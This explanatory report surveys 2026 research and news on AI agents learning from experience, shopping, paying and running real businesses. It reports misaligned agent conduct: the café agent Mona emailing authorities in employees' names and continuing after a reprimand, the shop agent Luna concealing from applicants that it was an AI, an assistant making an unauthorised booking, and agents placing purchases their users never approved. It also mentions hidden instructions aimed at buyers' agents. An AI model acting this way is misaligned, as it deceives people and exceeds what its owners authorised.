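In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in language models by training a small one, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the other nineteen with new questions, some of which required it to use a fact rather than just repeat it.

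The result depended heavily on how varied the training examples were. When the researchers trained the model repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, it answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The original model answered 91% correctly, under more lenient marking, when the fact was in its prompt.

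A further test showed that the forgetting came mainly from how the researchers taught the later facts. When they taught ten later facts by repetition, the model answered only 8% to 9% of questions about an earlier fact, however well they had taught that one. When they taught the later facts with varied examples instead, it answered 44% to 48%. Even when the repetition-trained model failed every question about a fact, the original statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the boost in probability that training had given it. Some of the forgetting may therefore be a failure to use stored information, which could be easier to repair than a complete loss.

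Facts are a simple case, because a changing world also requires new skills and the correction of old beliefs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a slightly larger model, Qwen3-8B, and none of them did well at everything:

- On three unrelated tasks in a row, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions improved the score on financial questions by almost 40%. After the next task, in biology, nearly all of that gain had disappeared. A method that trains each new version to stay close to the previous one ended with all three tasks at or above their starting level.
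- On facts that had changed in Wikipedia from month to month, the method that stayed close to its previous version did badly. Its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did better here.
- Reinforcement learning did poorly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward is mostly noise.

The bearing buyer would face all of these conditions at once, because suppliers change their terms suddenly, markets drift slowly, and luck affects the result of every purchase.

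Google has tried to reduce forgetting with a prototype network, Hope, in which some parts change quickly and others slowly. Hope did better than a standard design on several language tests, but Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not resolve the problem of forgetting. None of this work has shown a large general model learning from months of ordinary use while keeping its other abilities. The experiments on facts and methods used small models, so they provide little evidence about what the biggest developers could do with unpublished techniques.

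### Agents that live from their notes

Notes avoid catastrophic forgetting because the weights don't change. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tested how far an agent can get with them. From late March 2026, they gradually put six agents online with no assigned task except to keep themselves going. The underlying language models retained nothing from one session to the next, so each agent had to rebuild its situation every time it woke:

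1. A timer starts a session.
2. The harness puts the agent's own files into the prompt. They describe who the agent is and how it has decided to act.
3. The agent reads messages, looks up older memories and acts.
4. Background programs turn the session into short statements, link related ones, and pick out lessons that recur. The agent can then revise its files for the next session.

At first the timer woke one agent every five minutes, even at night, and the agent used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. It wrote in its logs that each new session read the previous session's diary and put together a "me" again. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and began its file with "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here."

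An agent called liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to record in their notes how far they trusted each contact. When one of them exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, it warned the others so they could avoid the same mistake.

After about ten weeks, the largest connected part of sami's memory held 2,690 items with 10,210 links between them. In a small test of twelve questions, following these links gave slightly more relevant answers than putting an index of the whole memory into the prompt (2.53 vs. 2.36 out of 3). It also used 721 tokens per question instead of 20,226, but the index-based answers were more comprehensive.

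None of the agents earned enough to keep running after its initial $600 ran out, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first income that an agent earned on its own was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of sami's essays in June. People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added software during the trial. In April, the researchers removed a standard instruction against pursuing self-preservation, and the agents became much more active afterwards. The trial shows that an agent can carry on from its diary for weeks, but not how much the diary improved its decisions, because so much changed along the way and there were no matching agents without notes.

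The bearing buyer can use notes instead of weight updates for anything a person would also write down, such as outstanding orders, the owner's preferences, a supplier's delivery times, and the lesson that short storms rarely matter. But a note helps only if the agent writes it and reads it at the right moment. An agent that ran a café in Stockholm forgot its earlier orders.

Notes are much less useful for improving a skill. If the model often miscounts lorries in poor light, a note can prompt it to look twice but won't improve its ability to see them. A person who has watched the same yard for a year can also recognise an unusual morning without being able to say why, and that kind of knowledge is hard to write down.

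### How much agents gain from experience

An agent that scores well after fifty tasks may have learned from them, or it may have been good from the start. To separate the two, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system both with its accumulated experience and from a fresh start on every task. They measured the gain as

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

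A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

In one of the six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and earns more by using fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

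The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the prompt, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, a playbook of lessons gained 8.6%, compared with 20.1% for the full history, and the playbook cost more than three times as much. However, one automated memory system matched the full history. The task sequences were only tens of tasks long, which favours keeping everything.

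*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one job, and later assignments build on earlier ones. For instance, an agent lists the bug fixes a chip needs, then later uses that list to adapt and test the fixes. The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed the first assignment in 85.8% of tasks but all five in only 23.3%, even with feedback and a second try.

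Poor learning is only one possible reason for this decline. To complete an assignment, an agent had to satisfy every point on a checklist, which averaged about 27 points, and the later checklists were longer. One failure also ended the series. The researchers did not repeat the test with the agents' memories wiped between tasks, which would have shown how much the retained knowledge helped. The harness did affect performance, though, since the same six models completed 28% of assignments on average in one harness and 17% in another.

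Agents do better when they can try something repeatedly and see the result. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave agents 12 hours on each of 134 demanding tasks in fields such as software, science and mathematics. On 17 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously, while the best of six fresh two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. This suggests that the agent benefited from its experience, and not only from having more chances to get lucky. On a different set of tasks, it was still 4.4 points ahead after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens rather than 200,000, although it could also keep files in both cases.

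The ByteDance researchers also found that, among models released since September 2025, the amount a model improved in its first two hours on a task doubled about every three months. But their agents received plentiful feedback. In one task, an agent submitted 224 attempts in 12 hours, and 27 of them noticeably improved its best result. A program that placed 224 orders for bearings to find out what works would accumulate far too much stock.

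### Is the missing ability a basic barrier?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued most prominently that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that he said this in June 2025 and predicted that the problem would not be solved within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that AI companies pay for practice environments in which a model learns to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. He argues that this would make little sense if the model could soon learn such things on the job, as people do.

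The computer scientists Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed argue more generally, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that the world is vastly more complex than any model or simulation of it, so a model has to keep correcting itself. But Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", which would make it a barrier for present systems but not a permanent one.

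By contrast, *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The bearing buyer's case supports this, because even 200 purchases a year, with a 500-token account of each, would take up only 100,000 tokens, a tenth of a million-token window. A better model released later could also read the same accounts, whereas lessons stored in the old model's weights would be harder to transfer.

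Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. The leading agents on sale still do not have weights that change with use. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (December 2026) reported that companies still had to guide their models repeatedly, as if they were new employees. Mark Girolami, a founder of the start-up in that report, blames the way companies design and deploy AI systems more than any fundamental limit of the models. His company sells a remedy that does not change the main model.

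The two sides often mean different things by learning. Patel means the way an employee gets better at the work itself over months. The tests give him some support, since the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, though the full gain would require a perfect score, which a person might not reach either. A long context and good notes may be enough for a system to remember what happened and avoid repeating a mistake, and the bearing buyer mostly needs that kind of learning. To get better at judging factory yards, it would have to wait for a new model, whose developer probably doesn't know about the yard.

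## Can it buy things by itself?

A program that has learned which storms matter still has to act on its forecast by buying 500 bearings and getting them into a storage room. A purchase takes about eight steps. In late 2026, companies sell agents that help consumers with most of these steps, but a person usually still approves the payment.

| Step | What agents do in late 2026 | What usually falls to a person |
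|---|---|---|
| Noticing a need | Watch the price or stock of a product the user has named | Deciding that the product is needed |
| Finding out the requirements | Ask questions and read the user's profile, but often miss something | Mentioning what the agent didn't ask about |
| Searching | Go through catalogues and shop websites | Visiting shops that block agents |
| Comparing | Match stated features well, but reviews and full costs less well | Checking expensive or unusual choices |
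| Filling a basket | Use a shop's special commands for agents, or click through its pages | Little, if the shop cooperates |
| Paying | Pay with a card the user has registered | Approving the purchase, usually every time |
| Arranging delivery | Pass on the address, but often fail on routes with several carriers | Booking complicated freight |
| Handling a wrong or missing item | Deal with routine returns, but often fail when documents disagree | Opening the parcel and settling disputes |

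### What the shopping products do

Amazon's Alexa for Shopping comes closest to buying things by itself. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, it buys a product automatically once the price reaches a level the user has set. The user chooses the product and the price, so only the timing is left to the program. A rule like this would not have triggered a purchase of the bearings, because their price was rising.

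Google's Universal Cart tracks prices and stock at several shops but doesn't buy anything automatically. On 4 November, Google also began introducing purchases inside its Gemini app and its search engine's AI Mode in Canada. Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that the customer pays with Google Pay and the shop remains the legal seller.

OpenAI ended its first attempt at AI shopping, Instant Checkout, in March 2026. Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, report that the process often went wrong and that merchants disliked the 4% fee. Its successor, ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November for a limited number of ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's personal agents, which it calls dots, find a product and prepare the order, and the user approves each purchase. Perez, in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet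 lets AI agents shop and check out for you*, reports that OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, category or period.

Meta launched its assistant Muse in early September. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) reports that Muse overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store ranking within ten days. By mid-November it had more than 10 million users. Hasmord's *Your Digital Assistant Can Shop Now* (2026) reports that Muse can buy from shops that run on Shopify's software, using Shopify's payment service. It can't buy from Amazon, which has blocked it. Muse has also made at least one booking that its user had not authorised.

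An agent that uses a shop's ordinary website has to find its way through menus, pop-ups and forms meant for people. On ClawBench, a test on live websites, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 33.3%, the highest in an excerpt from Steel.dev's leaderboard, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. Those models date from early 2026, so the figures probably understate what the newest ones can do. Shops can remove much of the difficulty by offering commands that an agent can call directly. Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* that Shopify extended such commands to its checkout in September. A browser agent can now update an order there and place it once the buyer confirms.

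### Finding out what the buyer wants

Shoppers rarely state everything they want at the start, and Visa designed its Agentic Commerce Benchmark, published in November 2026, around this problem. In one scenario, a customer who wants help choosing a television mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but not their budget, the video formats the set must support or that they need to play games on it. The model has to find these out through conversation.

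To pass, a model must uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, including buying nothing if no product fits, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Visa tested 22 models from 12 laboratories three times on each of 15 scenarios, for a total of 990 runs. The models passed 57.2% of the runs. The best models passed 82.2%, or 37 of their 45 runs, and the worst passed 28.9%, or 13 of 45.

The five models whose questions uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of the time, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Price mattered somewhat less, with the five most expensive models to run passing 67.1% of the time and the five cheapest 50.2%.

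In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, because a run also counted as a failure if the model bought without uncovering every requirement. But a shopper would prefer most other failures, such as the model giving up or asking for help, because they don't spend the shopper's money.

The models were also inconsistent. They passed all three tries in only 34.2% of the combinations of model and scenario. If every try were an independent 57.2% chance, three in a row would succeed

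0.572³ = 0.187, or 18.7% of the time.

If, on the other hand, each model either always passed a given scenario or always failed it, the figure would be 57.2%. The observed 34.2% lies between the two, so failures cluster in certain models and scenarios, but chance still plays a large part. For example, the results would fit a mixture in which half the combinations pass about 87% of the time and the other half about 27%. Both averages then come out right:

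(0.87 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.57 and (0.87³ + 0.27³) / 2 = 0.34.

An owner who could tell which purchases were in the easier half could leave those to the agent and make the rest themselves. Even in that half, an agent would get three purchases in a row right only about two-thirds of the time.

The benchmark tests only the choice of a product, though Visa plans to extend it to checkout, payment and placing the order. Visa sells payment and security services for agents, so it benefits if companies conclude that agents are promising but need safeguards. It has little reason to exaggerate how often agents fail, since it wants people to pay through them.

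### Using what the buyer has already said

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) examines more closely which requirements agents miss. The researchers, from the online retailer Shopee, built 662 tasks from a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products. Each task has about ten requirements. Some are in the shopper's request, some are in a stored profile that the agent has to open, and the agent learns the rest only by asking the right question. The agent has up to 100 tool calls to find one product that fits.

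The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, got 57.1% of the tasks right, and the weakest got 19.5%. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements stated in the request, but only about 70% of those it had to find in the profile or learn by asking a question. Almost every model opened the profile, so the main difficulty was using the information in it.

Vague requests were much harder than long ones. Average accuracy was 51.8% when a request hinted at one requirement or none, but 27.2% when it hinted at three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect. Bearings should therefore be easier to buy than sofas, because engineers specify a bearing by its dimensions and part number, while people often choose a sofa by taste.

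The models also differed in when they stopped. GPT-5.4 asked the shopper questions almost immediately and finished 99.4% of its tasks, but got only 47% right. Claude Opus 4.6 searched for longer and finished only 84.6%, but got about two thirds of those right. An agent that runs out of steps before it chooses leaves the task unfinished but doesn't buy the wrong thing.

This test used a simulated shop with fixed tools. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on the open web have trouble with facts as basic as the price, partly because many pages load their content only as the visitor uses them. In one task, which comes close to noticing a need, the agent receives a description of a person's tastes, based on past purchases, and has to suggest products without any request. The researchers judged the agents they tested largely inadequate for choosing products for a particular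 person. Both studies used models now several generations old, but the Visa results suggest that the problem of unstated wishes remains.

### Buying for a business

Alibaba.com, a marketplace where businesses buy from suppliers around the world, built a test for AI agents from its own records. Its president, Kuo Zhang, describes the test in *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (2026). The 107 tasks include procurement, shipping, product listings and after-sales service. Software grades the final state of the work rather than the agent's account of it. For instance, a shipping task counts as done only if the freight is on a route that exists.

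Alibaba.com tested 13 models. The best, Claude Opus 5, completed 61.7% of the tasks, or 66 of them, according to PYMNTS. No model led in every category. The one that did best at requests for quotes and market research fell behind on settling claims. Most failures involved holding many facts together:

- Agents missed signs of payment fraud in long email threads, where the evidence might become clear only after 300 messages.
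- They had trouble resolving disputes when the documents contradicted one another.
- They often failed to plan shipping routes with several legs.
- They miscalculated the landed cost, which is the full cost of goods on arrival, when several parts of it changed at once.

The landed cost can change which supplier is cheaper. Suppose a foreign supplier offers 500 bearings at $4 each and a local one offers them at $4.60. Freight from abroad costs $300, and customs charges 5% on the goods and freight together. The foreign order then comes to $2,000 + $300 + $115 = $2,415, or $4.83 per bearing, so the local order is cheaper. An agent that compared only the listed prices would choose the wrong supplier and have no obvious sign of its mistake.

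Running the agents costs little by comparison. Alibaba.com's announcement, *Alibaba's Accio Cuts AI Costs for E-Commerce Tasks by Over 50%* (2026), estimates that all 107 tasks cost a total of $9.51 with Anthropic's Claude Code and $3.69 with Accio, the agent that Alibaba.com sells. Even the higher figure is less than nine cents a task. On a $2,000 order, the cost of a mistake therefore matters far more than the cost of the model.

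Alibaba.com sells a specialised trade agent, so it has an interest in showing that general-purpose agents struggle with trade. But Zhang has not claimed that his own product solves the problem. In October he said that decisions on payments, procurement and budgets should stay with people, according to City News Service's *Beware of AI in E-Commerce, Alibaba Warns*.

### Bargaining with other agents

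Suppliers may soon use agents too. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude first interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent received $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods, made offers and haggled in ordinary language, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

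The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. They rated the fairness of individual deals close to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which suggests that it had inferred his taste correctly but not what he needed.

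Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The researchers could then compare how the two models did for the same people and goods.

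People with the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect.

The people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

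The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and none of the agents was trying to cheat. An actual supplier could use a stronger model than the buyer's, or hide instructions to the buyer's agent in a product page. Still, the experiment shows that by the end of 2025 models could complete a purchase from first offer to agreed price, if someone gave them money and people honoured the deals.

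### Permission to pay

ChatGPT Wallet shows how a company can let an agent pay without giving it a card number. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* describes the steps:

1. The user enters the card details once in a secure form, outside the chat.
2. The agent finds the product and prepares the shop's checkout page.
3. The user sees the shop, the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan.
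4. The card network issues a substitute card number that works only once, and the agent pays with it.

Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number, so a dishonest shop can't reuse it. The user can also catch an obviously wrong price or product when approving the purchase. Approval helps less with the failures in Visa's benchmark, because the approval screen doesn't show that the agent didn't ask about video formats.

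Some companies let users give permission in advance. In October, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which would let an agent spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, although Walmart could still ask for approval within the limit. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026) still described the profiles as planned. Fortune (2026) reports that users of PayBox, a wallet from the cryptocurrency company MoonPay, can set a limit such as $100 or ask to be notified before each purchase. The bearings would cost about $2,000, far more than any of these example limits.

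Unlike card payments, PayBox transactions don't depend on MoonPay's permission. A program could therefore hold money even if no bank accepted it as a customer, but it could spend that money only at shops that take this form of payment. Mastercard has announced that agents will be able to buy services such as advertising for a company, within the authority the company gives them.

Few people have given such permission so far. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said on 8 September: "We are seeing adoption for shopping, but not yet for autonomous payments." He said people compare products with AI and then pay on the seller's website, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*. He named trust as the barrier. In a Visa survey, only 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle their payments, although 72% had used an AI assistant. In a survey by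 the US National Retail Federation, only 6% of people who used AI for shopping also bought things with it, and 45% said nothing would persuade them to.

Jack Forestell, Visa's head of product and strategy, argued the next day in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch* (2026) that models already find products and navigate online shops quite well, and that the challenge is security, permission and reliability. But Visa's own benchmark, published two months later, makes ability and trust hard to separate. Agents chose badly in two cases out of five, so a shopper who refuses to let one pay may have judged its ability correctly.

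Permission may also expand without a deliberate decision. In June, Forestell expected that people would at first approve most purchases themselves. After a thousand approvals, he said, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" Those approvals would show that the owner seldom objected, but that is weaker evidence that the agent buys well than it seems, since participants in Project Deal didn't object to their worse bargains either.

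### Shops that keep agents out

Amazon blocked Muse soon after its launch. According to Infostart, Amazon complained that Meta had not notified it and that Muse does not identify itself as a bot while browsing, which Amazon considers a privacy and security risk. Amazon also has commercial reasons to block Muse. It offers its own shopping agent, and last year it earned more than $68 billion from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages and is not effective on an agent that goes straight to the product.

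de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, measured how common such obstacles are. In September, they sent two programs that openly identified themselves as automated to the home pages of 555 businesses. At 105 of them, or 18.9%, neither program could read the page. The share was about 8% for hotels and for sports venues, 29% for retailers and 43% for travel companies, though there were only 35 of the last. Some of these failures were technical faults, and others might have affected any visitor from the researchers' location in Canada.

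The researchers also examined four large companies in detail. Three blocked the openly automated programs from the pages with their offers, but let in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated while a person approved each step. The browser differed from the programs in several ways, so this doesn't prove that the programs were blocked for identifying themselves. If they were, shops are giving developers a reason to make their agents look like people.

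The law on AI shopping agents is unsettled. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its customers' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to announce that an AI agent was active. The ruling did not decide the case, so neither side's rights are clear yet.

### Missing prices

Even when an online shop lets an agent in, the agent may not find enough information to work out the full price. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues had their programs check, at 330 online merchants, whether one item delivered to an address in New York would cost no more than the displayed price plus 25%. One of the programs could work out the total from the public pages at only 18 merchants. At 178 it could not, because tax information was missing in 137 cases and shipping information in 41. At the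 other 134, the program couldn't find or read the right page, or the result was unclear under the scoring rules.

The true number is probably higher than 18. When an AI model rechecked 192 of the programs' findings on prices and terms, its results matched only 62% of them, and most of the errors made the merchants look worse than they were. The programs also stopped before the checkout, where a shop normally shows the total. ChatGPT Wallet users see the total there before approving a purchase.

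The missing total still makes suppliers hard to compare. To compare 20 of them, an agent may have to fill 20 baskets. Filling a basket can reserve scarce stock, create a customer record or trigger messages from a sales department, so a thorough search can affect suppliers before the agent buys anything. A human buyer would phone two or three suppliers and ask for a price including delivery.

### Who pays for a mistake?

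Suppose a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) uses this example to show why the dispute would be hard to settle. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction.

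The gap arises because a user typically gives an agent access to an account once, perhaps weeks earlier. That access still works at the checkout, and the shop can't tell that today's task was only to look at products. Luitel proposes that the AI company sign a record of each task's limits and that the shop check it before completing the sale. The shop would then refuse a purchase that breaks the limits, even if the agent has access to the account.

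Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates signed records of what the user authorised and of the basket the agent accepted. But a signature on the basket doesn't prove that the basket matched the user's request, and the protocol doesn't decide who bears a loss. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time, but it would not expressly require different companies' records to fit together.

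In the meantime, the ordinary card rules apply. Visa asks whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell acknowledged to Ortutay and Sweet that the customer and merchant might both do everything right and the problem lie somewhere between them, and said Visa was changing the data it collects to prevent this. Infostart notes that protection against unauthorised charges may not cover an agent's mistake, because the user gave it permission to spend. The bank would then treat the shirt as an authorised purchase even though the user considers it unauthorised.

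The owner of the program that buys bearings could face the same difficulty with a much larger bill. If the owner registered a card for "supplies" and the program ordered 500 bearings that nobody needed, the supplier would have a valid order and the bank would have a valid payment. The owner would probably have to rely on the supplier's returns policy, and might not discover the bearings until after the return deadline.

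## Can it get things done in the physical world, through people and robots?

When the 500 bearings arrive, somebody has to unlock the storage room, carry in perhaps 100 kilograms of boxes and check that they hold the right part. A program can't do this itself, but it can pay people to do it, persuade them to do it for free, or control a machine that does it. Agents hired people for ordinary jobs several times in 2026, and driverless cars carry passengers every day. Robots meant for a wide range of manual work are much less reliable.

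### A shop in San Francisco

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives agents real businesses to run and studies the results. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, rented a shop in the Cow Hollow district for three years at $7,500 a month. They gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

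Thirteen days later, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, listed the agent's tools, which include a bank account, sales and stock records, email, a phone system, the messaging service Slack, and the shop's website. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna can also see the shop through security cameras.

Before the shop opened, Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they had finished, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. It also hired a contractor to build furniture and shelves. Jobs like these suit an agent well because tradespeople already take orders by phone from customers they have never met, and a camera can show whether a wall has been painted.

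Luna also advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, held interviews and chose two full-time employees. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. Observer reports that Luna explained to an Andon Labs employee that leading with this fact "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site that summarised a Bloomberg report. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) recounts that Felix Johnson, who got one of the jobs, asked during his interview whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna said no.

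Managing the shop went less well than setting it up. Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and got an employee to come in at the last minute. NDTV reports that missing shifts closed the shop for three days. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. It also bought too many scented candles, a mistake mentioned in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

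Luna had cameras but did not fully understand the shop. In photographs of the floor, it repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes both remarks.

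### The first dismissal

In August, Luna became the first of Andon Labs' agents to dismiss a worker, though people did much of the work. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. According to Stan, the dismissal then went as follows:

1. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules.
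2. It asked Luna whether the worker was still a good fit.
3. Luna recommended ending the employment.
4. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Petersson said a human manager would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. Luna already had all the information it needed, and its judgement was reasonable once somebody asked the question, but it failed to raise the question on its own.

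### The shop's losses

Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Later in the spring, Luna put its monthly costs at about $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a shortfall of $6,300 to $8,300 a month, or $31,500 to $41,500 over five months. When an SFGate reporter visited in September, the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and that $40,000 drop is within this range.

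The cost estimate still looks low. After the rent, it leaves only $6,800 a month for two full-time employees, stock and the model's tokens. The SFGate reporter wrote that revenue lagged far behind the token costs. Either sales had fallen since the spring or the estimate left out some of the cost of running Luna.

The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. He wanted to buy an Olipop soda, but the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it to him, so he had to order it from Luna by telephone. Luna misheard "Olipop" and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The clerk standing nearby could have sold it to him faster with an ordinary till.

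Losing money doesn't prove that Luna is a worse manager than a person would be. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs didn't open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. The staff also weren't trying especially hard to sell, Johnson told Axios (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was well behind the best models by the end of the year. But news reports about the shop's manager brought in curious visitors for free, an advantage most shops lack.

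### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' second business depended more on official approval. The company rented a café in Stockholm and handed it to an agent named Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Mona's short instructions were to make a profit, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

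*The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. When applying for the outdoor seating permit, Mona sent the police a sketch of the pavement, although it had never seen the street, and they returned the application for changes.

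A bigger obstacle was BankID, the digital identity that Swedes use to sign contracts and deal with the authorities. Mona had no BankID, so it chose companies that didn't ask for one. It signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall without comparing prices, and ordered internet service by email. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, it had to ask people for help with the business registration and tax filings, which required BankID. Mona could therefore get most of what it needed, but it chose suppliers based on whether they would accept it as a customer rather than on price.

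While applying for an alcohol licence, Mona concluded that officials would take a person more seriously, so it emailed them in the name of an Andon Labs employee. After a reprimand it promised to stop, but soon afterwards it sent another message in a different employee's name. Nobody had authorised the emails, and they hid who was writing. Andon Labs could easily discover them because it could read everything Mona sent.

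Mona was more open with job applicants than Luna was. The first line of its advertisement said an AI was doing the hiring, and about 30 people applied, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona turned down applicants with doctorates and engineering backgrounds in favour of people who had made coffee for a living. It first offered to meet candidates at the café, which it could not do, then switched to remote interviews. It hired two baristas and often messaged them in the middle of the night.

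### Six thousand napkins

Mona's orders for the small café included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window.

Forgetting can explain duplicate orders, but some of Mona's purchases made no sense even the first time. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026). The baristas put such purchases on a shelf visible to customers and called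 it the "Hall of Shame".

Mona made these mistakes because it lacked facts about the kitchen that anyone standing in it would notice, so a better memory would not have prevented them. For the same reason, it booked a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, though the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A program that orders bearings to a rented storage room could easily make this mistake, and it might not detect it until the supplier charged for a second delivery.

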